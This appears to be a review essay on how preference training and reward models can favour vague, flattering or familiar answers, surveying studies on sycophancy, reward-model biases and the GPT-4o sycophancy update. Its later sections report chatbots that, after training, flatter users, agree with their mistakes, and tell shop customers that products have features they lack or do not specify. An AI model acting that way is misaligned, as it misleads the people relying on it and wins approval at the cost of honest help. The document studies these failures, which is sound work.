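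In HH-RLHF, the 14-point penalty covers both admitting uncertainty and dodging the question. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from it never to express uncertainty, rather than to help where it can. The features also leave much of this dataset unexplained, achieving only 30% of a reward model's improvement over chance at predicting raters' choices, compared with 93% in Chatbot Arena.

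### Opinions, sympathy and Reddit comments

PRISM invited people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where being noncommittal could help an answer most. Raters disliked definitive opinions, but they disliked a refusal to give any opinion even more. A neutral, formal tone raised an answer's win rate by 9 points, and substantive information about abortion raised it by 11. Leaving out substantive information about Israel and Palestine lowered it by 18. Few pairs involved either subject (4% and 2%), but the results suggest that raters wanted a balanced answer with facts in it. Such raters would prefer the detailed overview of rent control to the one that says people feel strongly on both sides.

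The clearest result in the other direction is that raters in PRISM favored generic emotional support. This preference may be reasonable, since someone who describes a bad week may want sympathy more than a plan. But it still rewards text that would suit almost anyone in distress, and a reward model trained on it could favor similar text even when a question needs a plan.

Reddit users seem to favor vagueness too, since encouragement and a lack of data both raised a comment's win rate. The choices come from upvotes on comments that people wrote for one another, and jokes and slang didn't hurt a comment's chances. The result is also harder to interpret because the feature groups encouragement with anecdotes that offer no guidance. "I joined a startup in 2019 and it folded in eight months" is such an anecdote, but it is much more specific than "follow your heart."

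The descriptions can be rough in other ways. On Reddit, a feature described as long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes raised the win rate by 29 points, while one described as detailed, multi-sentence responses with explanations lowered it by 10. The two features must capture different things, but the descriptions don't make the difference clear. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the underlying answers.

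These findings are all correlations. For example, actionable answers may win because they are also better organized. Training could still favor actionable answers in that case, because a reward model can learn any feature that predicts raters' choices, whether or not it caused them.

The choice of prompts is a more serious limitation. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because raters would probably have chosen mainly on correctness. Those are also the questions on which a specific claim is easiest to prove wrong. If vague answers win because raters catch mistakes in specific ones, the effect would be weakest in the conversations that remained. The results are good evidence about what raters prefer in advice and opinion, but they don't test this explanation.

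### Reward models and answers that sound comprehensive

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models directly with counterfactual pairs. They took 78 questions about research on language processing from an existing dataset and generated 22 similar ones. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer as a broad overview that mentioned many aspects without explaining any of them. It then rewrote the overview to be precise and concrete, expanding on the most relevant aspect and keeping roughly the same length.

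The researchers compared the two rewrites and left the original answer out of the comparison, because rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, such as making the wording smoother. If they had compared the overview with the original, only the overview would have had such changes. Rewriting twice gives both versions a similar chance of having them.

In one example, the question was how researchers have studied clarification questions, which a system asks when a request is unclear. The concrete answer discusses how models such as BERT and GPT made these questions fit their context better. The vague answer covers data, methods, evaluation, applications and challenges, and its statement that researchers use "automated and human-centric metrics" would be true of nearly any topic in language processing. The human judges preferred the concrete answer, while the reward model scored the vague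 one higher.

Four reward models, ranging from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs on average. Their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. For list formatting, they differed only about 15% of the time. The preference for vague versions fell considerably after the models were retrained on pairs in which the vague version loses.

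A skew of 61% is modest. With 100 questions, the margin of error is up to about ten points either way, so the true figure could be only slightly above half. The skew also measures how often a reward model scores the vague version higher, but not by how much. Suppose it scores the vague version 0.1 points higher in 61 pairs and the concrete version 1 point higher in the other 39. The skew is 61%, but the concrete versions score 0.33 points higher on average, so training on these scores might well make answers more concrete.

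Formatting may account for some of the result. In the published example, the vague version has labels such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications," while the concrete version is continuous prose. In a separate test, the same reward models preferred more structured answers 89.5% of the time. An instruction to touch on many aspects naturally produces something like a list, so a reward model that favors lists could choose the vague version for its format rather than its vagueness.

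Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general language models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked the models only to say which answer was better or declare a tie. Of the five properties tested, the models differed most from people on vagueness and length. They chose vague versions more often than people did, and they chose versions that agreed with the user about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. All three models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may judge differently.

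### The people behind the comparison

Crowdworkers in the United States and United Kingdom judged the pairs for the other four properties, but three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs because those questions required knowledge of the field. Their reported agreement rate implies that they were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. They knew what the experiment was testing, and they had chosen research questions because a preference for vague answers to them would be a clear flaw.

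The authors may well have chosen the better answers, but their choices can't show what ordinary raters would prefer. Someone who has never heard of BERT might find the overview more useful, or at least more impressive. Similarly, in some of the personality studies, people with less training were more accepting of generic sketches. The disagreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured could therefore partly reflect a difference between experts and non-experts, with the reward models' choices closer to those of non-experts. To find out, researchers would need to show the same pairs of answers to both groups.

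The experiment also tested only vagueness that comes with breadth. An overview of a research field still tells a newcomer which topics exist. A truism such as "Be true to your values" lacks even that information, and a reward model that gives overviews high scores might score it poorly. No one tested these reward models on pairs of a concrete recommendation and a truism of the same length, which would be the closest equivalent of Forer's personality sketch.

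### Where the reward models got their labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in Skywork, the dataset on which all four reward models were trained. They describe its labels as human choices. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list format, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On this account, people's habits created patterns in the data that the reward models then exaggerated.

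But people supplied few of the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of the 81,973 pairs in the collection's first version:

| What decided which answer was better | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People's ratings of helpfulness | 7,221 | 9% |
| A rule about refusals | 6,709 | 8% |

Liu and colleagues also credit people with the labels in the last row, but they say they formed those pairs by preferring a refusal when the prompt was harmful and a helpful answer when it was not. A person's opinion of the two answers therefore decided the label in about 9% of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection, in which the shares may differ somewhat.

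The reward models' preference for vague answers therefore can't be confidently attributed to raters who let vague claims pass. The models learned mostly from ArmoRM, another reward model, which had scored five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. Any bias in ArmoRM's scores would influence which answers were chosen and rejected, and could pass to the new reward models without a rater ever seeing the answers.

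The subject matter of the training data is another possible cause. Half of the pairs that ArmoRM labeled are math problems and another 14% involve coding, while only 8% are requests for advice. Training on which proof or program is better may teach a reward model little about whether an overview of a research field is too shallow, so its preferences on such questions may be largely accidental. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a newer generation of these reward models, and even a reliable finding about the older ones may not apply to them.

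The training labels don't obviously favor vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that vagueness had about the same correlation with winning in the training data as with their own choices between the rewritten answers. Yet the reward models trained on those labels chose the vague rewrites much more often than the researchers did. Either the models exaggerated a weak pattern in the labels, as happened with length, or they were responding to something else in the rewrites, such as the list-like format.

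### When detail misleads the judge

Some judges make the opposite mistake and trust an answer because it looks detailed. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) call this concreteness bias, which they define as giving more credit to answers with specific details, such as numbers, technical terms and citations of authorities. To measure it, they wrote pairs of answers in which the better one was plain and the worse one looked more concrete but contained a serious error. They kept the longer answer in each pair to less than twice the length of the shorter one, because an earlier test suggested that length had little influence below that ratio.

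They had 14 such pairs and showed each in both orders, for 28 judgments per model:

| Judge | Type | Chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General language model | 93% |
| Llama 3 70B | General language model | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | General language model | 61% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | General language model | 43% |
| PandaLM | Language model trained as a judge | 14% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Reward model | 100% |
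| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Reward model | 100% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Reward model | 71% |
| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 57% |

PandaLM chose the flawed but concrete-looking answer in 24 of 28 judgments, while GPT-4o did so twice and two of the reward models never did. So by 2024 the stronger judges were usually not misled by false detail, at least in examples this obvious. With only fourteen pairs, small differences between judges mean little, and Park and colleagues note that real models may not produce such deceptive answers.

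Concreteness bias is compatible with the preference for vague overviews. The pairs written by Park and colleagues test whether apparent detail can hide an error, whereas those of Bharadwaj and colleagues vary depth without deliberately adding errors. A judge could fail both tests by rewarding whatever looks thorough, such as a page of invented statistics or an overview with eight headings. If these judges are responding to the appearance of thoroughness, the question of whether they prefer specific or vague answers is partly misplaced, because they aren't checking how much either answer rules out.

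Efforts to correct concreteness bias could encourage vagueness. Park and colleagues built a training set of 8,504 pairs in which the rejected answer is polished but wrong. In 3,062 of them, the rejected answer is a strong model's response to a slightly different question, and it typically has a more concrete style. All 8,504 pairs went into the first version of the Skywork collection, where they make up the 10% labeled by GPT-4. A reward model is supposed to learn from these pairs that a polished answer can be wrong, but it might also learn that concrete-looking answers tend to be rejected, and so score vague overviews higher.

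Nobody has tested this. A fairly easy test would be to train two reward models, one with these pairs and one without, and compare their scores on the vague and concrete rewrites. The test would be worth running because, in a small result from Park and colleagues, training a reward model to resist one misleading cue apparently made it more vulnerable to another. Adding their data to the FsfairX reward model raised its accuracy on pairs designed to expose length bias from 41% to 82%. But its accuracy on another of their tests, where the wrong answer repeats a familiar fact or saying, fell from 92% to 58%.

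### Empty and overly broad claims

Researchers have also asked language models to rate single sentences that sound deep but mean nothing, which psychologists call "pseudo-profound bullshit." An example is "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) had several models rate 30 such sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 meant "fairly profound." GPT-4 gave an average rating of 3.70, while 198 people in an earlier study gave an average of 2.56.

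GPT-4 inflated its scores by about the same amount for every kind of statement, including mundane ones and genuine motivational sayings. If a judge adds one point to every answer, the ranking stays the same, so empty answers gain no advantage. But if developers keep every answer above a fixed score, the extra point lets more empty answers pass.

Several smaller models overrated mainly the meaningless sentences, which would favor those sentences in a comparison with meaningful ones. These included both versions of Llama 2 tested, one with preference training and one without. The version with preference training gave higher ratings overall, so Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that such training might make a model more credulous, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that. With a few rated examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored the meaningless sentences about as people did. Telling it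 to reason step by step made no significant difference.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with claims that were meaningful but possibly too broad. The claims were generics, which are general statements with no word like "some" or "most," such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." This leaves out how many people benefit and by how much, so a patient whom statins failed to help wouldn't refute it. Yet it isn't vague in the way a truism is, because it could mean that statins help nearly everyone, which would rule out far more than a report that they helped the people in one trial.

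The researchers took 18 findings from psychology and medicine and wrote generic, past-tense and hedged versions of each. They collected ratings from 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, and 50 runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On a 5-point credibility scale, ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 1.05 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.69 points higher. Psychologists and biomedical researchers were a little over 0.2 points more skeptical than laypeople.

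Both AI systems gave similarly generous ratings to the past-tense and hedged versions, so their high ratings don't show a particular preference for broad claims. They seem to rate scientific findings as credible regardless of wording. DeepSeek's explanations often cited related research or a scientific consensus, and its higher rating may have been justified in some cases. As with GPT-4's ratings of the pseudo-profound sentences, a uniform increase would not change which version wins a comparison.

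Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best communicate a statistically significant, medium-sized finding, for example that a treatment works. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment," in 52% of its runs. Only 6% of the people who picked a wording chose it, and many people called it overconfident. Most preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment." To justify its choice, ChatGPT-5 wrote that the generic was direct and easy for non-experts to use, and that hedging could "dilute the message." DeepSeek chose the generic in only 4% of its runs, so developers could reward quite different summaries depending on which of the two systems they used as a judge.

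## Flattering and familiar answers

Raters can also like an answer because it agrees with the user, or because it reads like a lot of other text. Neither quality depends on how specific the answer is, but a model that learns to give such answers may please people without telling them much.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as praising weak work or accepting a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large analysis of whether raters encourage this. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices.

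No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Raters also favored truthful answers.

To test cases where agreement and truth conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared a reply that convincingly agreed, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

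The 95% figure may reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement, since the bare corrections had no detail. The researchers had also used another reward model's scores to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, but did not select the corrections this way. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up mostly preferred the explained corrections to the agreeing replies, though less reliably when the misconception was harder. They were judging somebody else's mistake, and people may like corrections less when the mistake is their own.

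Using this reward model to select answers or train a model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers deferred less to users' wrong beliefs. But as Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased toward work that users said they liked, and it repeated more of their mistakes. It did both to some extent before reinforcement learning began, so that stage can't be the only cause.

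### When the user is right

Agreeing with a user is flattery only if the user's claim doesn't warrant it, but Sharma and colleagues' regression did not estimate the effect of agreement separately for users who were right and those who were wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. An AI grader gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested. It also scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

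| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and they narrowed the gap, especially in Community Alignment, where a single language model wrote all the answers to a prompt. Without ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment.

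The gap also depended on the kind of claim. An invalid moral claim might be that it is fine to secretly read a partner's messages.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

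In HH-RLHF, raters' preference for agreement mostly disappears when the user's moral claim is invalid, and in Community Alignment it reverses slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore consider it too simple to say that raters prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. Much of the preference occurs where agreement is appropriate. A reward model could still learn from these cases to associate agreement with reward in general, and then reward it when the user is wrong.

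Chatbot Arena is the exception, with a gap of 23.4 points on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rater's role matters. Arena voters are ordinary users who may pick whichever answer they personally like. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were told to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. This fits the personality studies, in which people accepted a description more readily when they thought it was about them. But the datasets also differ in their topics and answers, and some groups in the table may have little more than 100 examples, so a single figure could easily be off by ten points.

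### Grading instructions and user profiles

Flattery can also enter training through an AI judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. Their request did not mention agreement, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

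The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on the judge's scores. For each value, they trained one copy with a judge instructed to emphasize the value and another with a judge instructed to emphasize its opposite. On a separate test, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time and the second 36.93%, compared with 37.89% for a copy trained with neutral instructions. The gap between the two groups had the same direction for all 20 values and grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap was positive for some values and negative for others. Developers could therefore introduce flattery without intending to, but the effect was small even with values selected to produce it.

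Information about the user had a larger effect, without any further training. The researchers tested 14 finished models on messages designed to elicit agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The profiles and users were artificial, so these figures don't show how often flattery occurs in ordinary use.

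This complicates personalization, one of the remedies for vagueness. Knowing that a user has bad knees lets a model recommend swimming instead of "an activity you enjoy," but a profile can also indicate what the user would like to hear. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it.

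### Why good news seems more personal

Flattery can make an answer seem more accurate and better tailored than it is. Lee tested this with 238 people, who filled in questionnaires about astrology and personality and then invested imaginary money over ten rounds. Each person then read made-up predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. A random half read that they were rational investors who would earn higher returns, and the other half that they were impulsive and would earn less.

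The table shows the ratings of the AI's predictions on a scale of 1 to 7, adjusted for differences between participants.

| Quality | Positive prediction | Negative prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.20 | 3.83 | 36% |
| Personalized | 5.50 | 3.88 | 42% |
| Reliable | 4.30 | 3.39 | 27% |
| Useful | 4.53 | 3.72 | 22% |

The largest difference was in how personalized the predictions seemed, although none had anything to do with the participant. The effect was about the same whether the predictions were attributed to astrology or to personality psychology. A generic answer can feel tailored if it is flattering, so a preference for tailored answers may offer little protection against generic ones.

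Nobody received a neutral prediction, so the experiment can't show whether good news raised the ratings or bad news lowered them. Some participants may also have invested sensibly, which would make the positive prediction more accurate for them. Lee varied how favorable the predictions were, not how vague they were, so the experiment adds to Forer's results but doesn't repeat his test.

### The GPT-4o update

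OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025 that flattered users, and started to reverse it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its account doesn't establish how much each change contributed. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI didn't test specifically for flattery before release, and it went ahead because the trial users liked the model.

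A thumbs-up rates one answer on its own, as Forer's students rated their sketch, and records only a first reaction. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Raters and familiar text

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Verbalized Sampling* to illustrate how preference training narrows what models write. They attribute this partly to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read.

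Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity with a base model, meaning a language model that has had only its initial training. The higher the probability it gives to an answer, the more typical the answer is. They write the reward, leaving aside random error, as

r = true value + α log p

Here p is the base model's probability for the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more familiar of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

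To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer that was more typical than its rival by one standard deviation of the typicality differences between paired answers would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

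One of two equally correct answers may be clumsy or badly organized. A base model may also assign such text a lower probability, so α could partly measure a preference for good writing. The calculation doesn't adjust for length either.

In a broader check on four datasets, five base models gave the winning answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. However, GPT-4 had labeled one of the datasets, and other models had supplied most of the labels in another, Skywork. On the two datasets that people had labeled, the range was 52% to 61%.

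### How a small bias narrows the output

Even a slight preference for familiar text can make a model repeat itself. In the formula from the fitness example, training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), and a weaker penalty for straying from the starting model means a larger β. If the starting model is the base model, adding the typicality term gives

new probability ∝ p^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × true value)

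The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to." (*Verbalized Sampling* writes the exponent as 1 + α/β, because it uses β for the strength of the penalty.) When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so how often the model gives each one depends only on the first factor, with its exponent.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and α is 0.5. After training with β = 1, the model tells them 58%, 27% and 15% of the time. With β = 5, the figures are 83%, 14% and 3%. The two rarer jokes together fall from 50% to 17%, although no rater thinks they are worse.

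The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula because they come from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057, and with β = 5 the exponent is only 1.03. The direction of the effect is the same, but its size in long answers depends heavily on how weak the penalty is.

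Training also doesn't always leave a model's answers less varied than people's. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the answers of four small trained models with human answers to surveys and programming problems. On the surveys, three of the four models repeated themselves more than people did. On the programming problems, some models were more varied than people and others less.

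### Judges and predictable stories

If training makes a model write predictably, it might also make it favor predictable writing as an AI judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Each copy wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

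The researchers measured how surprising each successive token in a story was to the other family's base model. Stories by the trained OLMo-2 copies were 7% to 9% less surprising than those by the untrained copy, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. Almost all of the drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then left the writing about as predictable by this measure. However, the stories written after preference training were more familiar to each family's own trained model than the earlier ones.

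The judges' preferences hardly changed. By the best estimates, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to pick the predictable story as the better of two. The study used only ten writing prompts, so an increase of about 5 points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. The stories in each pair also came from models at different stages of training, so a preference for predictability is hard to separate from a preference for the work of more highly trained models.

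Asking instead which story was more creative was a poor way to counter familiarity. None of the trained judges reliably preferred a story to its own words in scrambled order, and the Zephyr copy trained only on example answers picked the scrambled version 87% of the time.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but failed because the less predictable stories too often contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Eight pairs is a tiny sample, but the result strengthens the doubt about α, since raters who choose familiar text may be choosing text that makes sense.

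### Specific answers can be familiar or flattering

Familiarity depends on how probable the wording is, not on how specific the claim is. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is specific and easy to predict. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found that names such as Elara and Elias recur in stories by 20 language models. Without countermeasures, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, on average. The name Elara is no vaguer than Maud, but people who have read many of these stories will have seen it before.

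Raters' tastes don't necessarily cause such habits. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study that traced one model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Vague text can also be unfamiliar. A base model would assign low probability to "every harbor is a question the tide has asked," but the sentence would rule out nothing for the person with the startup offer. Flattery, too, can be specific or vague.

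Stock encouragement such as "Great idea! Follow your heart" can be vague, familiar and flattering at once, and a rater's recorded choice doesn't show which of these qualities led them to prefer it. The difference matters when developers try to correct the reward. Checking whether the user's idea is good would catch unwarranted praise but not the vague advice to "Follow your heart". Penalizing familiar wording would discourage both sentences, but also plain facts such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

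## What training does to the answers

Many raters choose concrete advice, but some reward models score vague overviews higher, so preference training could make a language model's answers either more concrete or vaguer. Researchers have to compare answers from before and after the training to see which happens.

### Specificity before and after

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured specificity directly. It trained two versions of a small Llama 3.1 model on the ratings people had given chatbot answers two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned an adjustment for each person. Then 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked with four unlabeled models side by side: the two trained versions, the starting model, and a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions.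 The conversations covered the participants' values, a controversial subject, their emotional wellbeing and anything else they liked.

GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 on four traits. For specificity, it scored concrete, tailored content high and generic platitudes low. The last column of the table shows how much a participant's rating of a conversation (out of 100) rose with each extra point of a trait, holding length and the other traits constant.

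| Trait | Change with training | Effect on rating per point |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Taking clear positions | −0.11 | Not significant |

Training on people's choices therefore made the answers more specific, the opposite of Barnum-style drift. Participants also rewarded specificity more than any other trait. The answers became more flattering too, and slightly less likely to take a position, which fits the earlier finding that PRISM raters disliked definitive opinions.

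Some of the gain in specificity may come from length. The trained versions' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the starting model and 262 for the model with a description of the user. These are very short answers, so another 50 characters could easily hold an extra detail. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length when they estimated what participants rewarded, but not when they measured the change in specificity. GPT-5.4 gave consistent scores when it graded the same answers again, but it scored concreteness rather than truth, so an invented detail might have counted as much as a real one.

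Meta had already put the starting model through preference training, so the experiment shows only what a further round did. The first round could have had a different effect.

Comparing the two trained versions roughly tests the theory that averaging over people produces bland compromises. If the theory were right, training on each person's own ratings should have helped much more than training on everyone's. Participants rated the individually trained version 5.78 points above the starting model and the version trained on everyone's ratings 4.33 points above it, a difference of only about 1.5 points. However, each person had supplied few ratings, perhaps too few for the model to learn what made that person different.

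### A shop where customers can't check

*Machine Bullshit* reports a much worse result. Liang and colleagues tested chatbots in a simulated online shop where a customer chooses among three products, such as televisions. The customer sees only the prices, but the chatbot also sees a table of eight features for each product, with some entries marked "not specified." The customer asks which products have a feature they need, then buys one or leaves.

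In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead of human customers to produce the training data. The model compared pairs of conversations and chose the one with better service before finding out whether the product had the feature. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train each of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. As training went on, the Llama 2 chatbot's customers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse, until on average they would have been better off buying nothing.

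In the earlier model of a single rater, these customers have no chance of noticing a mistake because they can't see the features. An invented feature should therefore earn as much approval as a real one, and more than an honest "I don't know."

To test this, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of its table, with the feature the customer wanted present, unspecified or absent. An AI judge recorded what the chatbot told the customer. The table shows the results for Llama 3 before and after training.

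| The chatbot's information | Said the feature was present | Said it was uncertain | Said it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before training, the chatbot usually admitted when it didn't know. Afterwards it did so less than 10% of the time and mostly promised the feature instead. Llama 2 changed in much the same way, with correct admissions falling from 61.7% to 10.9%.

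"This television has HDR" is a specific claim that anyone with the manual could check, but it gives a customer little help in choosing a television if the chatbot says it about nearly every one. The three versions of the table were equally common, so a customer with no other information would give the feature a 33% chance of being present. Before training, hearing from the chatbot that it was present would raise this to 73%, but after training, only to 39%. By the measure used for the startup advice, the average information in the chatbot's reply about the feature fell from 0.47 bits to 0.11.

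Liang and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot had lost track of the facts. They asked it directly whether the product had the feature and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between these beliefs and what the chatbot told customers. An index near 0 means that its claims follow its beliefs, or consistently reverse them as a liar's would. An index near 1 means that its claims have little to do with its beliefs. Training raised the index from 0.38 to 0.67. They conclude that the chatbot had not become much more confused about the products, but had become less committed to reporting what it knew. This depends on treating the probability of a single word as a belief, which they acknowledge may miss some of the model's uncertainty.

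### Vagueness and false confidence together

An AI judge also looked for the four forms of bullshit in the chatbots' answers. All four became more common in the shop. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each form affected the value of the customer's purchase, with the other three held constant. A purchase was worth 1 if it was the cheapest product with the required feature, somewhat less if a cheaper one also had the feature, and −1 if it lacked the feature. Buying nothing was worth 0.

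| Form | Increase with training (points) | Effect on value before training | Effect on value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | −0.58 | −0.53 |

In one example of the increase in empty rhetoric, a customer needed an OLED television. The table didn't list the screen type for two of the televisions, and the third had an ordinary LED screen. Before training, the chatbot said so. Afterwards, it said that the first two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks," which sounds like praise for an OLED screen, but it didn't say whether either television had one.

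When the product was a microwave, the trained chatbot made a definite false claim instead. The customer needed a quick-start button, which the table listed for two models and left unspecified for the third. The chatbot said all three had the button and recommended the third, which was the cheapest. In both cases, training replaced a useful "not specified" with a more encouraging answer, though only the first answer was vague.

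The vague forms did little measurable harm. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect on purchases at any stage, and the modest harm from weasel words disappeared after training. Paltering became almost twice as harmful. After training, an answer with paltering led to a purchase worth 0.89 less on average than a similar answer without it. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is nearly the difference between buying nothing and buying the wrong product.

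These estimates probably understate the harm of vagueness. An answer that dodges the question about the OLED screen may count as both empty rhetoric and paltering, and the regression could assign all of the harm to paltering. The estimates also compare each answer with others from the same chatbot. After training, the usual alternative to "it may have HDR" was a flat claim that it did, so a weasel word could seem harmless because the alternative was worse.

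### Outside the shop

The increases were much smaller on other kinds of questions. Liang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays one of 100 assistants, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser. All four forms rose by about 7 to 10 points. On a set of political questions, weasel words rose by 9.8 points, empty rhetoric by 6.1, and the other two forms by about 4.

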